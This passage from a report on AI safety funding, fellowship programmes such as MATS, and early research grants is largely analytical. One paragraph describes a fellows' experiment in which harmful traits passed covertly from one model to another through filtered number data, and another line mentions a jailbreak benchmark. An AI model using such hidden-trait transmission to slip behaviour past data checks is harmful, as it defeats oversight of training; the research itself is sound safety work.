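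Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most AI models, announced a larger contribution in October 2026. It will give British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The $250 million total is Nvidia's own valuation. The gift will help researchers who already have jobs and need computing power, but it pays no salaries. Some of it will also go to laboratories with wider interests, including one at University College London that explores new designs for open-source AI.

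### From a grant to a salary

Before a grant to an organisation pays a researcher, the funder usually has to investigate the organisation and approve a budget, and the organisation then has to advertise a post and find someone who can do the work. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, but hiring may take much longer than approval.

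Salaries are only part of the budget. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* finds from the tax returns of two nonprofits that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. It suggests that an employee costs about twice their gross salary once taxes, insurance, offices and computing are included.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, received over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It plans to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 within a year. Assuming a salary of $150,000 each, 30 researchers would cost about $4.5 million a year, and $30 million would last just over six and a half years. The money would run out sooner because FAR.AI also plans to support more than 20 fellows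 a year and hold more workshops.

The same arithmetic suggests that Coefficient's $1 billion cannot all fund new jobs soon. At $400,000 a person, it would pay for 2,500 people for a year, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025, which included many people paid by companies and governments. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing, so part of the money will go to existing researchers rather than new hires. That spending may still help recruitment, since frontier AI companies compete for the same people.

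University researchers also have a problem with timing, because a doctorate takes four years or more and a one-year AI Forge award covers at most a quarter of that. FLI used to offer a fellowship for doctoral students working on existential risk from AI, but it accepted no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme. Lack of money is probably not the main reason, as FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. Its only open grant programme in November 2026 was for people who make online content about AI risk.

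### Few grantmakers and fewer donors

Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time. Of its 119 staff who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI. Manifund's estimates for all thirteen funders, including Coefficient, add up to about 140 full-time staff, some of whom work in operations or communications. If the funders gave away the $1.85 billion they expect to in 2026, that would be about $13 million per staff member.

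Funders can save time by making larger grants and checking them less. Coefficient has done both, and it accepts that it will turn down good proposals to concentrate on its biggest bets. Faster decisions help people who would otherwise take another job while they wait, but they leave less time to find out whether an organisation can use the money well. It's too early to know how the large grants of 2026 will turn out.

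Grantmakers are scarce, yet SFF can distribute $63 million with twelve part-time evaluators. SFF probably needs so few because it chooses among people who have already applied. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and increasingly looks for missing organisations and for people to found them, which takes much more work per grant. In September 2026 Coefficient said it was hiring aggressively, but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October.

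For small grants, money can still be the constraint. The fund grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants in the summer of 2026. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got nothing from that round.

The field also depends on very few donors. Manifund estimates that Coefficient provided roughly 70% of the money in 2025. Its share is forecast to fall to a little over half in 2026, but that drop overstates the diversification. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also put up $29 million of SFF's 2026 round, and Tallinn paid the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. An applicant who approaches all three funders can therefore be asking the same two people for money, and a change of mind by either could affect all three.

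More money from AI companies would reduce this dependence, but the field would then depend more on those companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models its grantees might criticise. Some funders try to avoid such conflicts. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient by default gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees propose.

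### One per cent and one third

Hinton thinks companies should pay far more for AI safety work. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), he says that philanthropists fund most of it, while 99% of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and 1% to safety. His 99-to-1 remark in 2023 was about people rather than money.

Hinton gives no source for the figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Google DeepMind spent $1.6–15 million a year on its safety team, or 0.2–1.5% of its total expenses of about $1 billion. The estimate covers only one company, a few years ago, and depends on a guess about the team's size.

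Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies allows another rough check of Hinton's 1%. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* assumed a cost of $600,000 per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, the 373 staff would cost about $224 million a year, which would be 1% if the four companies' combined spending were about $22 billion a year. Safety's share of the money is probably smaller than its 3% share of the staff, because the companies spend so much on computing. But this estimate leaves out the computing time that safety teams use, which outsiders can't measure and which might raise the share considerably.

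In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Suppose a company has a research budget of $1 billion and spends 1% of it, or $10 million, on safety. To raise safety's share to a third without increasing the budget, it would have to spend $333 million on safety and cut everything else from $990 million to $667 million. Without cutting anything, it would have to spend $495 million on safety, about 50 times what it spends now. Either change would be drastic, and a company that made it alone would fear falling behind competitors.

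Public funders also put far less than a third of their AI research money into safety. In 2023 and 2024, NSF announced $10 million a year for AI safety research, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. That was about 1% of NSF's annual computer science budget of about $1 billion. Safety's share of NSF's AI funding would be higher, since only part of that budget goes to AI, but a third of even a modest AI budget would be many times $10 million.

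Charities cannot make up the difference. Even if all the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 went to safety research, it would be a third of a research budget of only about $5.6 billion, and Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI alone in 2023. The target is also hard to enforce, because companies could meet part of it by relabelling other work as safety research. This would be especially easy for a company that counts safety as part of every key team's work, as Anthropic does.

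### What persuaded the largest funder

Coefficient gives two main reasons for its growth. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly) sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also came to expect it sooner, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the growth of AI companies' revenue and everyday use of the models. The second is that Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and wants to enlarge the field before their money arrives, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

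The funder does not mention Hinton, Bengio or any public warning in either reason. This is some evidence that speeches did not drive the growth, although a funder explaining its strategy has reason to stress its own judgement over other people's influence. Scientists' warnings may still have contributed indirectly, by changing other experts' beliefs or making potential donors take the subject seriously.

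The timing fits that modest role. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety eight years before Hinton left Google, and Good Ventures later gave money to support his advocacy, so some of the influence ran from funders to Hinton. SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so the warnings of 2023 produced no lasting jump there. Coefficient's figures rose sharply in 2024, which the warnings might help explain, as might ChatGPT and the models that followed it. Coefficient's biggest increase came in 2026.

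A well-known scientist may influence funders more by proposing a project they can fund. In 2026, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after Coefficient and Tsimerman first spoke.

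## Training programmes and what becomes of their graduates

About 80% of the people who complete one of the better-known AI safety fellowships seem to stay in the field. Nobody knows how many of them would have entered it anyway, because no major programme has published a comparison of its graduates with the applicants it turned away.

### The usual route in

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took one of BlueDot Impact's introductory courses. She decided to change careers, and a grant from Coefficient Giving let her leave her job and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she co-wrote a widely used test of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition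 funding* describes four past recipients, including Souly. Funders don't usually publicise grants that failed, so her path was probably smoother than most.

Many newcomers start as she did, with an introductory course. Those who want to do technical work may then take an engineering course such as ARENA, which teaches the machine-learning skills that safety research needs. After that they apply for a fellowship, such as MATS, Astra or the Anthropic Fellows Program, and then for jobs.

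In practice people skip stages. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay analysed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship first. Of 218 people from MATS, seven had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), one newcomer reports getting a place with OpenAI's safety team despite having no machine-learning experience on their CV.

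### What a fellowship offers

MATS has run since early 2022. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks of research on alignment, security or governance, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and free housing, meals and travel. Each fellow joins a "stream" under one or more mentors, who are unpaid and work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. MATS also employs research managers who, according to its *Research Manager*, talk to fellows and mentors, comment on papers and make sure each project has a workable plan.

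The MATS stipend has changed little since the winter of 2023–24, when the programme cut it from $40 to $30 an hour. The current $5,000 a month is about $29 an hour for a forty-hour week. Anthropic pays its fellows more than three times as much, $3,850 a week for four months, and also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, according to AI Safety Tracker's *Anthropic Fellows Program May 2026*. Astra, which the research centre Constellation runs in the San Francisco Bay Area, can last six months.

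One project that Anthropic lists shows what fellows can do in that time. The fellows took a model that was fond of owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it became fond of owls too. Harmful traits also passed from one model to the other, even after the fellows had strictly filtered the data, but only when the two shared a base model. This matters for safety because companies often train one model on another's output, and checking that output for anything suspicious might not be enough.

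MATS has grown steadily, and its number of mentors has grown faster than its intake. The summer 2025 figures below come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, and are less reliable than the others, which come from MATS itself.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

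In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. If each has 120 places, MATS will train about 360 people a year, compared with 213 in its first five programmes combined.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS (2026), in *MATS fellow selection*, describes how the programme narrowed them down:

1. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
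2. A language model scored the rest against fixed criteria. On the empirical track, the largest part of the score was for research skills (50%), followed by technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). About 600 people went through.
3. Those 600 applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list.

MATS multiplies an applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose a hypothetical physicist scores 8 out of 10 for research, 5.8 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. If MATS classes her research as distant, her research score falls to 4.8 and her total is 5.5. With directly relevant research of the same quality, her total would be 7.1. The reduction is defensible because a ten-week programme leaves little time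 to learn a new subject, but it makes the fellowship harder to enter for the people whom public appeals to scientists are meant to attract.

MATS offered places to about 5.5% of applicants. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%, and Pivotal, which trains researchers for both technical and policy careers, typically accepts about 3%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors. If all 600 people in the last stage spent that long, their applications took about seven working years in total. Of those 600, 480 got no offer. In the summer 2026 round, 569 MATS applicants, or 26%, had applied before (MATS, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*).

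Applications to MATS predict fellows' performance poorly. In three earlier cohorts, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how well they then did. Coding skill may still matter, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and most of those had done well on the test. But the results suggest that some of the applicants MATS rejects are about as good as some of those it accepts.

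### Grants for the months in between

Newcomers without a fellowship may need money to live on while they study or look for work. Coefficient Giving used to provide it through its career development programme, open to applicants from any country and at any career stage. The programme paid for degrees, unpaid internships and independent study, and would also pay for a professor's sabbatical. Applicants wrote a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and Coefficient aimed to review applications within six weeks.

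BlueDot helped to review the applications from May 2026 and took over the programme on 4 September, supported by a grant from Coefficient. Manifund reports that BlueDot's own career transition grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000. Applying takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about 12 days. BlueDot also makes "rapid" grants of up to $20,000, which are probably most of its grants, since its average grant is about $7,200.

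BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* lists the grant conditions as of April 2026. Recipients had to work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates, have a longer review every three months and write a short report at the end. BlueDot wanted them to meet people, try short projects and apply for jobs, rather than spend six months "alone with a laptop". It gave them introductions and regular advice.

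The new arrangement is faster but may be narrower. In April BlueDot's grants were for people in its own network, such as those who had taken or helped to teach its courses. If it has kept that rule, a chemistry professor with no connection to BlueDot would have to join its network before applying. It is also unclear whether BlueDot will pay for doctorates as readily as Coefficient did.

Coefficient's programme had a rule to fund people only where its money would make a difference, so it could turn down a strong applicant who had equivalent support from elsewhere. Bryce Cai, another of the four recipients, estimated that without his grant he would have entered the field several months later. Starting a few months earlier is useful, but it's a much smaller effect than recruiting someone who would otherwise have done something else.

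### Where graduates go

MATS says that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded AI safety organisations. Clay's preliminary figure for the nine fellowships is also around 80%. A third of the people in his data are from MATS, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

Clay describes the 80% figure as "more directional than a conclusion". He produced it quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and judged by eye who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition. His data also include people who were still in a fellowship, which may have raised the figure.

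He was more precise about movement between programmes:

| Fellowship | People in the data | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, seems to prepare people for other fellowships, while few people do another one after MATS. Doing a second fellowship is sometimes reasonable, since changing careers can take longer than three months. But someone on a second fellowship still counts as working in AI safety, even if they took it because they couldn't find a job.

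MATS's own surveys have a similar problem. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but this includes 29% who were doing alignment research independently, many of them presumably on grants or savings. The other 49% were working or interning on alignment or control. A follow-up on the 36 fellows who stayed for an extension after the winter of 2023–24 found 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months. However, MATS also reports that a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 17% had found no employment and only 6%, or two people, were at technical safety organisations.

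Only 72 of about 157 former fellows (46%) answered the 2024 survey, and 56 of them (78%) were working on alignment. The share among all former fellows could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are probably more willing to fill in a survey about their careers. MATS's selection analysis treats its later alumni survey as an upper bound for this reason.

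Other programmes publish less. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but she found no definition of an impactful role and no number of graduates. The claim by LASR Labs, a London research programme, that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. Talos gives numbers, 58 out of 83 (70%), in an appeal for donations. Only two of the 17 publish the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

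The older figures may also be a poor guide to the current intake. Thomas-Walters cites a review of talent constraints for the forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If 80% stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, compared with about 440 if McAleese's headcount grew by 40%. Part of the gap comes from graduates who do more than one fellowship, work part-time or already had a safety job. Even so, the field seems unlikely to find posts for 80% of graduates, and the share who stay will probably fall.

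### Why 80% is not the programme's effect

If a programme publishes only the share of its graduates who work on AI safety, readers can't tell how many of them would have done so anyway. In a hypothetical example, a fellowship accepts its top 100 applicants and narrowly rejects the next 100. Eighteen months later, 80 of the fellows and 65 of the rejected applicants work on AI safety. If the two groups were about equally promising, the fellowship caused roughly 15 of the 80 careers. If only 20 of the rejected applicants had entered the field, it would have caused roughly 60.

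The comparison may underestimate the value of fellowships in general. Perhaps 20 of the rejected applicants got into another fellowship and found their jobs through it. The gap of 15 would then measure what this fellowship added to the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for one more programme. Deciding whether to support fellowships at all requires something closer to a comparison with having no fellowships.

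The timing of the count may also matter. If 77 of the rejected applicants were working on AI safety after three years, the fellowship would mostly have brought careers forward. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told Thomas-Walters that this is the programme's main aim, to move talented people into AI safety as fast as possible. MATS doesn't expect every one of them to owe their career to the programme. That is a reasonable aim if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away. But a figure of 80% could describe a programme that gives 100 people a six-month head start, which adds 50 years of work, or one that creates 50 new thirty-year careers, which adds 1,500.

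A fellowship can also change who gets a job without enlarging the field, as when it helps one of two equally good candidates get an organisation's only vacancy. Fellows' accounts suggest that this happens to some extent. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Greater research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Greater skill benefits the field, but a stronger CV may only help a fellow get a job that someone else would have taken. It can still help employers, who save time when a programme has already screened the candidates.

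MATS has tried to measure its effect by asking its alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but those two words cover a wide range of probabilities. Ten per cent thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Some individual accounts are stronger. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS.

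But 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters plausibly argues that people willing to do unpaid research for ten weeks are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

### Why nobody has followed the rejected applicants

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group, even though all of them reject most of their applicants, score them and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, a standard method for studying grants and competitive programmes. Suppose a programme admitted every applicant who scored at least 70. A researcher would plot the share later working on AI safety against the score, separately for those above and below 70, and look for a jump at the cutoff. Someone with 71 is probably no better a researcher than someone with 69, so a jump there would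 probably be due to the programme. Most outcomes can be found on LinkedIn and in publication lists, and the study could use past applicants, though programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using their data.

The method depends on scores near the cutoff being close to chance, and there is some evidence that they are. In one exercise that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher compared initial and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale (the standard deviation was 1.37). One of the two strongest performers was initially rated "below average". MATS's weak correlations between applications and performance are further evidence.

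Small cohorts are a more serious difficulty. In the invented example, with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point gap runs from about 3 points to 27. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR only 12 to 16. With 30 in each group, the interval would run from −7 to 37, which is consistent with the course having no effect. Programmes would therefore have to pool their data or combine several cohorts.

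Some programmes also have no fixed number of places. A participant in the discussion of the audit who has worked for ML4Good, which runs short training camps, explained that a programme with room for 25 may take only the 15 who meet its standard, so those admitted are not a random selection of applicants. However, the same person expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates, which is enough for a comparison near the cutoff. The 63-person waiting list for MATS's summer 2026 cohort would be an obvious place to start.

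The same person also objected, more convincingly, that a programme may exist mainly for its best few participants. If three of 15 fellows do most of the important work, comparing the 15th and 16th candidates leaves out the people who matter most. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference to those near the cutoff. Both could be right, since a brilliant fellow might have entered the field anyway but founded an organisation only because of the programme. Studying candidates near the cutoff would show whether the programme should take 130 people instead of 120, but wouldn't settle whether it is worth running.

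A lottery among the strongest applicants would give clearer results. Kidd opposes one for MATS because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. He also says that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is too long when transformative AI may be a few years away. The mentors' preferences are a real obstacle to a lottery. The objection about delay is less convincing because MATS has run since 2022, and the people it rejected in its early years have had plenty of time to find jobs or give up. Neither objection applies to studying past applicants.

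Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. It has published some modelled returns for a different set of careers grants, which cover several causes besides AI. That round drew 474 applications and led to about $13 million in grants. Coefficient estimates an average social return of roughly 5,500 times the money, but calls its estimates early and uncertain. Such a model, like 80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot's courses, depends on a guess about how many people would have changed careers anyway.

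ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good says it will try to add one for its next cohort.

### Too many juniors and too few people to supervise them

Even if fellowships do turn people into researchers, they may produce the wrong kind, since most of the thousands of fellows who graduate in 2026 will be junior. John Teichman's interviews for MATS Research pointed to a shortage of people to supervise beginners. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact reports that the more than ten hiring managers it spoke to most wanted people who could lead work independently and contribute straight away.

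*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on an earlier set of 31 interviews, sorted safety researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments on an existing research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. In 2024 the big AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators. They still do, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments. His interviewees also said senior engineers use AI tools better than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. MATS Research hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts deserve some caution.

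Research managers could relieve part of the mentor shortage by checking on fellows' progress, so that each mentor can take more fellows. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The job requires management skills and some knowledge of safety research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. But a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

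People with that kind of experience find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and other fields. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most fellowships select for research skills, so an experienced manager may not find a suitable programme. A few new programmes are designed for senior people, including some for established mathematicians.

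One reply to the objection is that the field has to train juniors to have seniors later. Someone who joined MATS in 2022 has had four years to gain experience, and some former fellows run their own organisations. Fellowships also help with hiring. Teichman found that employers trust a reference from a researcher they know more than interviews, credentials or even publications, and newcomers have few ways to get one outside a fellowship. Mentors also appear to be getting easier to find. MATS reports having 20 in the winter of 2023–24 and about 100 in the summer of 2026.

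These replies justify having fellowships, but they make a weaker case for adding many more junior places. Organisations are short of people to employ and manage a fellow for years, even when a mentor can supervise her for ten weeks. Some of Teichman's interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Extra training money would probably do more good paying for longer placements and research managers, or helping experienced people move into the field, than producing another thousand juniors.

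### Graduates who join AI companies

Fellowships may also train people who go on to speed up AI development. Many mentors work for frontier AI companies, which can hire the fellows they like. According to Anthropic, more than 40% of the first cohort of its fellowship joined the company full-time. Anthropic does not say what jobs they took, and some may be doing the same safety research as before.

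A rough early estimate from Clay's data is that about 30 people (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. This leaves out those who joined safety teams, so the share working for these companies in any role must be higher. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. That is probably too low, since someone who had left safety for a capabilities job might not have wanted to tell MATS.

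Defenders of the programmes argue that the safety field is so much smaller than the capabilities field that even a programme that loses many of its graduates to capabilities work improves the balance. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 50,000 people working on capabilities, a ratio of 50 to 1. A programme trains 500 people, and half of them go into capabilities work while the rest go into safety. Safety then has 1,250 people and capabilities 50,250, so the ratio falls to about 40 to 1. If only 4.5% went into capabilities, the ratio would fall to about 34 to 1.

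The arithmetic is right, but it rests on the assumptions that everyone has an equal effect and that the ratio is what matters. Fellowships choose unusually able people, and one of them might advance capabilities more than dozens of average engineers. Someone who thinks society mainly needs more time before powerful AI arrives would also object to anything that speeds up its development, however many safety researchers it produces. And a person's job title doesn't determine whether their work advances capabilities, because safety research can itself make AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

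Doubt about whether fellowships changed people's careers limits the credit the programmes deserve for graduates who do safety research, but it also weakens this objection. Many of the fellows who joined AI companies had the skills to get jobs there without a fellowship. If most of them would have done so anyway, the programmes deserve little blame for their capabilities work. A study of rejected applicants could test this by recording how many joined AI companies, and in which roles.

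## Case reports: AI pioneers who warned in public

The effect of public advocacy on scientists' careers is even harder to measure than that of a fellowship, because a fellowship has a list of applicants, while a scientist who gives a speech rarely learns who was listening. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the best-documented cases. Russell's advocacy has the clearest link to early research grants, and Bengio's to a new institute, which he founded after changing his own research. Hinton is the most famous, but it is hard to name a researcher who changed topic because of him.

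Tracing a case means checking that events happened in the right order and looking for people who explain why they acted. If a donor attends a conference, gives $10 million days later and says the scientists there convinced him, the scientists probably had some influence. Without them, he might still have given the money later, or to a similar project. Tracing also misses anyone who changed fields and never said why. Famous cases make public warnings look more effective than they are, because journalists seldom profile a professor whose warnings had no effect.

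### Appeals for researchers and appeals for restraint

Two scientists may describe the same danger but need different people to act if one wants more safety researchers and the other wants a pause in AI development. A recruiting appeal works only if researchers change topic. A call for a pause could succeed without anyone changing topic, and even if it failed, it could still draw hundreds of people into safety research.

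| Appeal | Request | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on keeping AI robust and beneficial | Researchers and funders |
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | AI companies |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Mainly governments |
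| Hinton's advice in *The Godfather in Conversation* | That young researchers work where they could make the most impact | Young researchers |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Companies and public funders |
| Bengio's podcast interview, April 2026 | Researchers and engineers for his institute, LawZero | Researchers |

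Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the May 2023 statement, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Altman could sign it without changing what anyone at OpenAI worked on, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence that research is shifting toward safety. The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was about the speed of AI development rather than recruitment.

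On 16 September 2026, Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) describes him as joining the call to slow AI development. If hearing him leads an AI student to work on safety, he has recruited someone without trying to. Such effects may be large, but they are almost impossible to trace.

### Stuart Russell and the letter of January 2015

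In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the letter and helped write the accompanying list of research priorities. Other signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, the founders of DeepMind and, according to Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding*, Stephen Hawking.

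Elon Musk attended the conference and then promised $10 million for research. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

Case reports rarely provide a clearer motive. But FLI was distributing Musk's money, so it had a reason to present its own letter as the cause. Musk was also already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), so he was evidently interested in the subject before January. The letter probably affected when he gave, and perhaps how much, because it showed that well-known researchers would welcome the money. It is harder to say how much credit Russell deserves, since FLI organised the letter and dozens of prominent people signed it.

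FLI planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in the first round and keep the last $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It received almost 300 proposals. In *And the winners are…*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2015), announced 37 winning teams on 1 July. They were to share about $7 million over three years, including $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. The other 36 averaged about $150,000.

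Some of the winners were already in the field, so a grant could help them do more but didn't recruit them. Bostrom had published a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligence the year before, and Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the problem.

Others were established academics from elsewhere in AI, and two of them are closer to what a recruiter would hope for. Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main professional association, proposed to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers never anticipated, which he described as a break with traditional AI research. Manuela Veloso, a former president of the same association, wanted to make robots and other AI systems explain their decisions.

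Other projects might have suited an ordinary AI funder. Stefano Ermon of Stanford proposed methods of probabilistic reasoning with guarantees about their worst errors, which would be useful for safety and much else. A few projects had little to do with controlling advanced AI, such as one on its economic effects and one on autonomous weapons. So the programme produced fewer than 37 new teams of safety researchers. But even a third of that number would have mattered if the reader of McAleese's count was right that at most 30 people worldwide were then working on existential risk from AI.

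Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funding without its grant, but doubted that most would have. It was more confident that the extra proposals it paid for would have received nothing from this competition, because Musk's contribution was capped. It also wanted to spare good applicants a rejection that might put them off the subject. These are Open Philanthropy's own guesses from the time of the grant, but few funders publish such guesses.

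The small grants also made the competition less attractive to some researchers. Based on reviewers' comments, FLI advised finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy they wondered whether so little money was worth writing a long proposal. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, possibly for this reason. Deep learning, which Hinton and Bengio pioneered and which now underlies nearly all leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

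Paul Christiano, one of the grantees, proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted if she had been involved in the decision, so that she doesn't have to approve every step. He later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He has advised the US government on testing frontier models since 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

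The 2015 grant probably explains only part of this, since Christiano wrote the proposal himself and so must have cared about the problem before he had the money. The grant may have let him work on it sooner or longer. His career also shows why a recruit's contribution is hard to measure, because the training method he helped develop has also advanced AI capabilities.

Russell also won a grant. His project, like Christiano's and one led by Owain Evans, was about how machines could learn what people value. Open Philanthropy thought such early attempts might prove useful, though it had little confidence about which research directions would matter. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which later received the $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The competition had given the funder an early look at his ideas, so the letter may have helped lead to the centre.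 But Russell was among the most prominent people in AI and could probably have raised money for a centre without the competition.

The centre has also given people who entered the field later a place to work. Alexandra Souly had already decided to change careers when she interned there, so Russell helped her by providing that place, which may be just as valuable as persuading people.

### Geoffrey Hinton after Google

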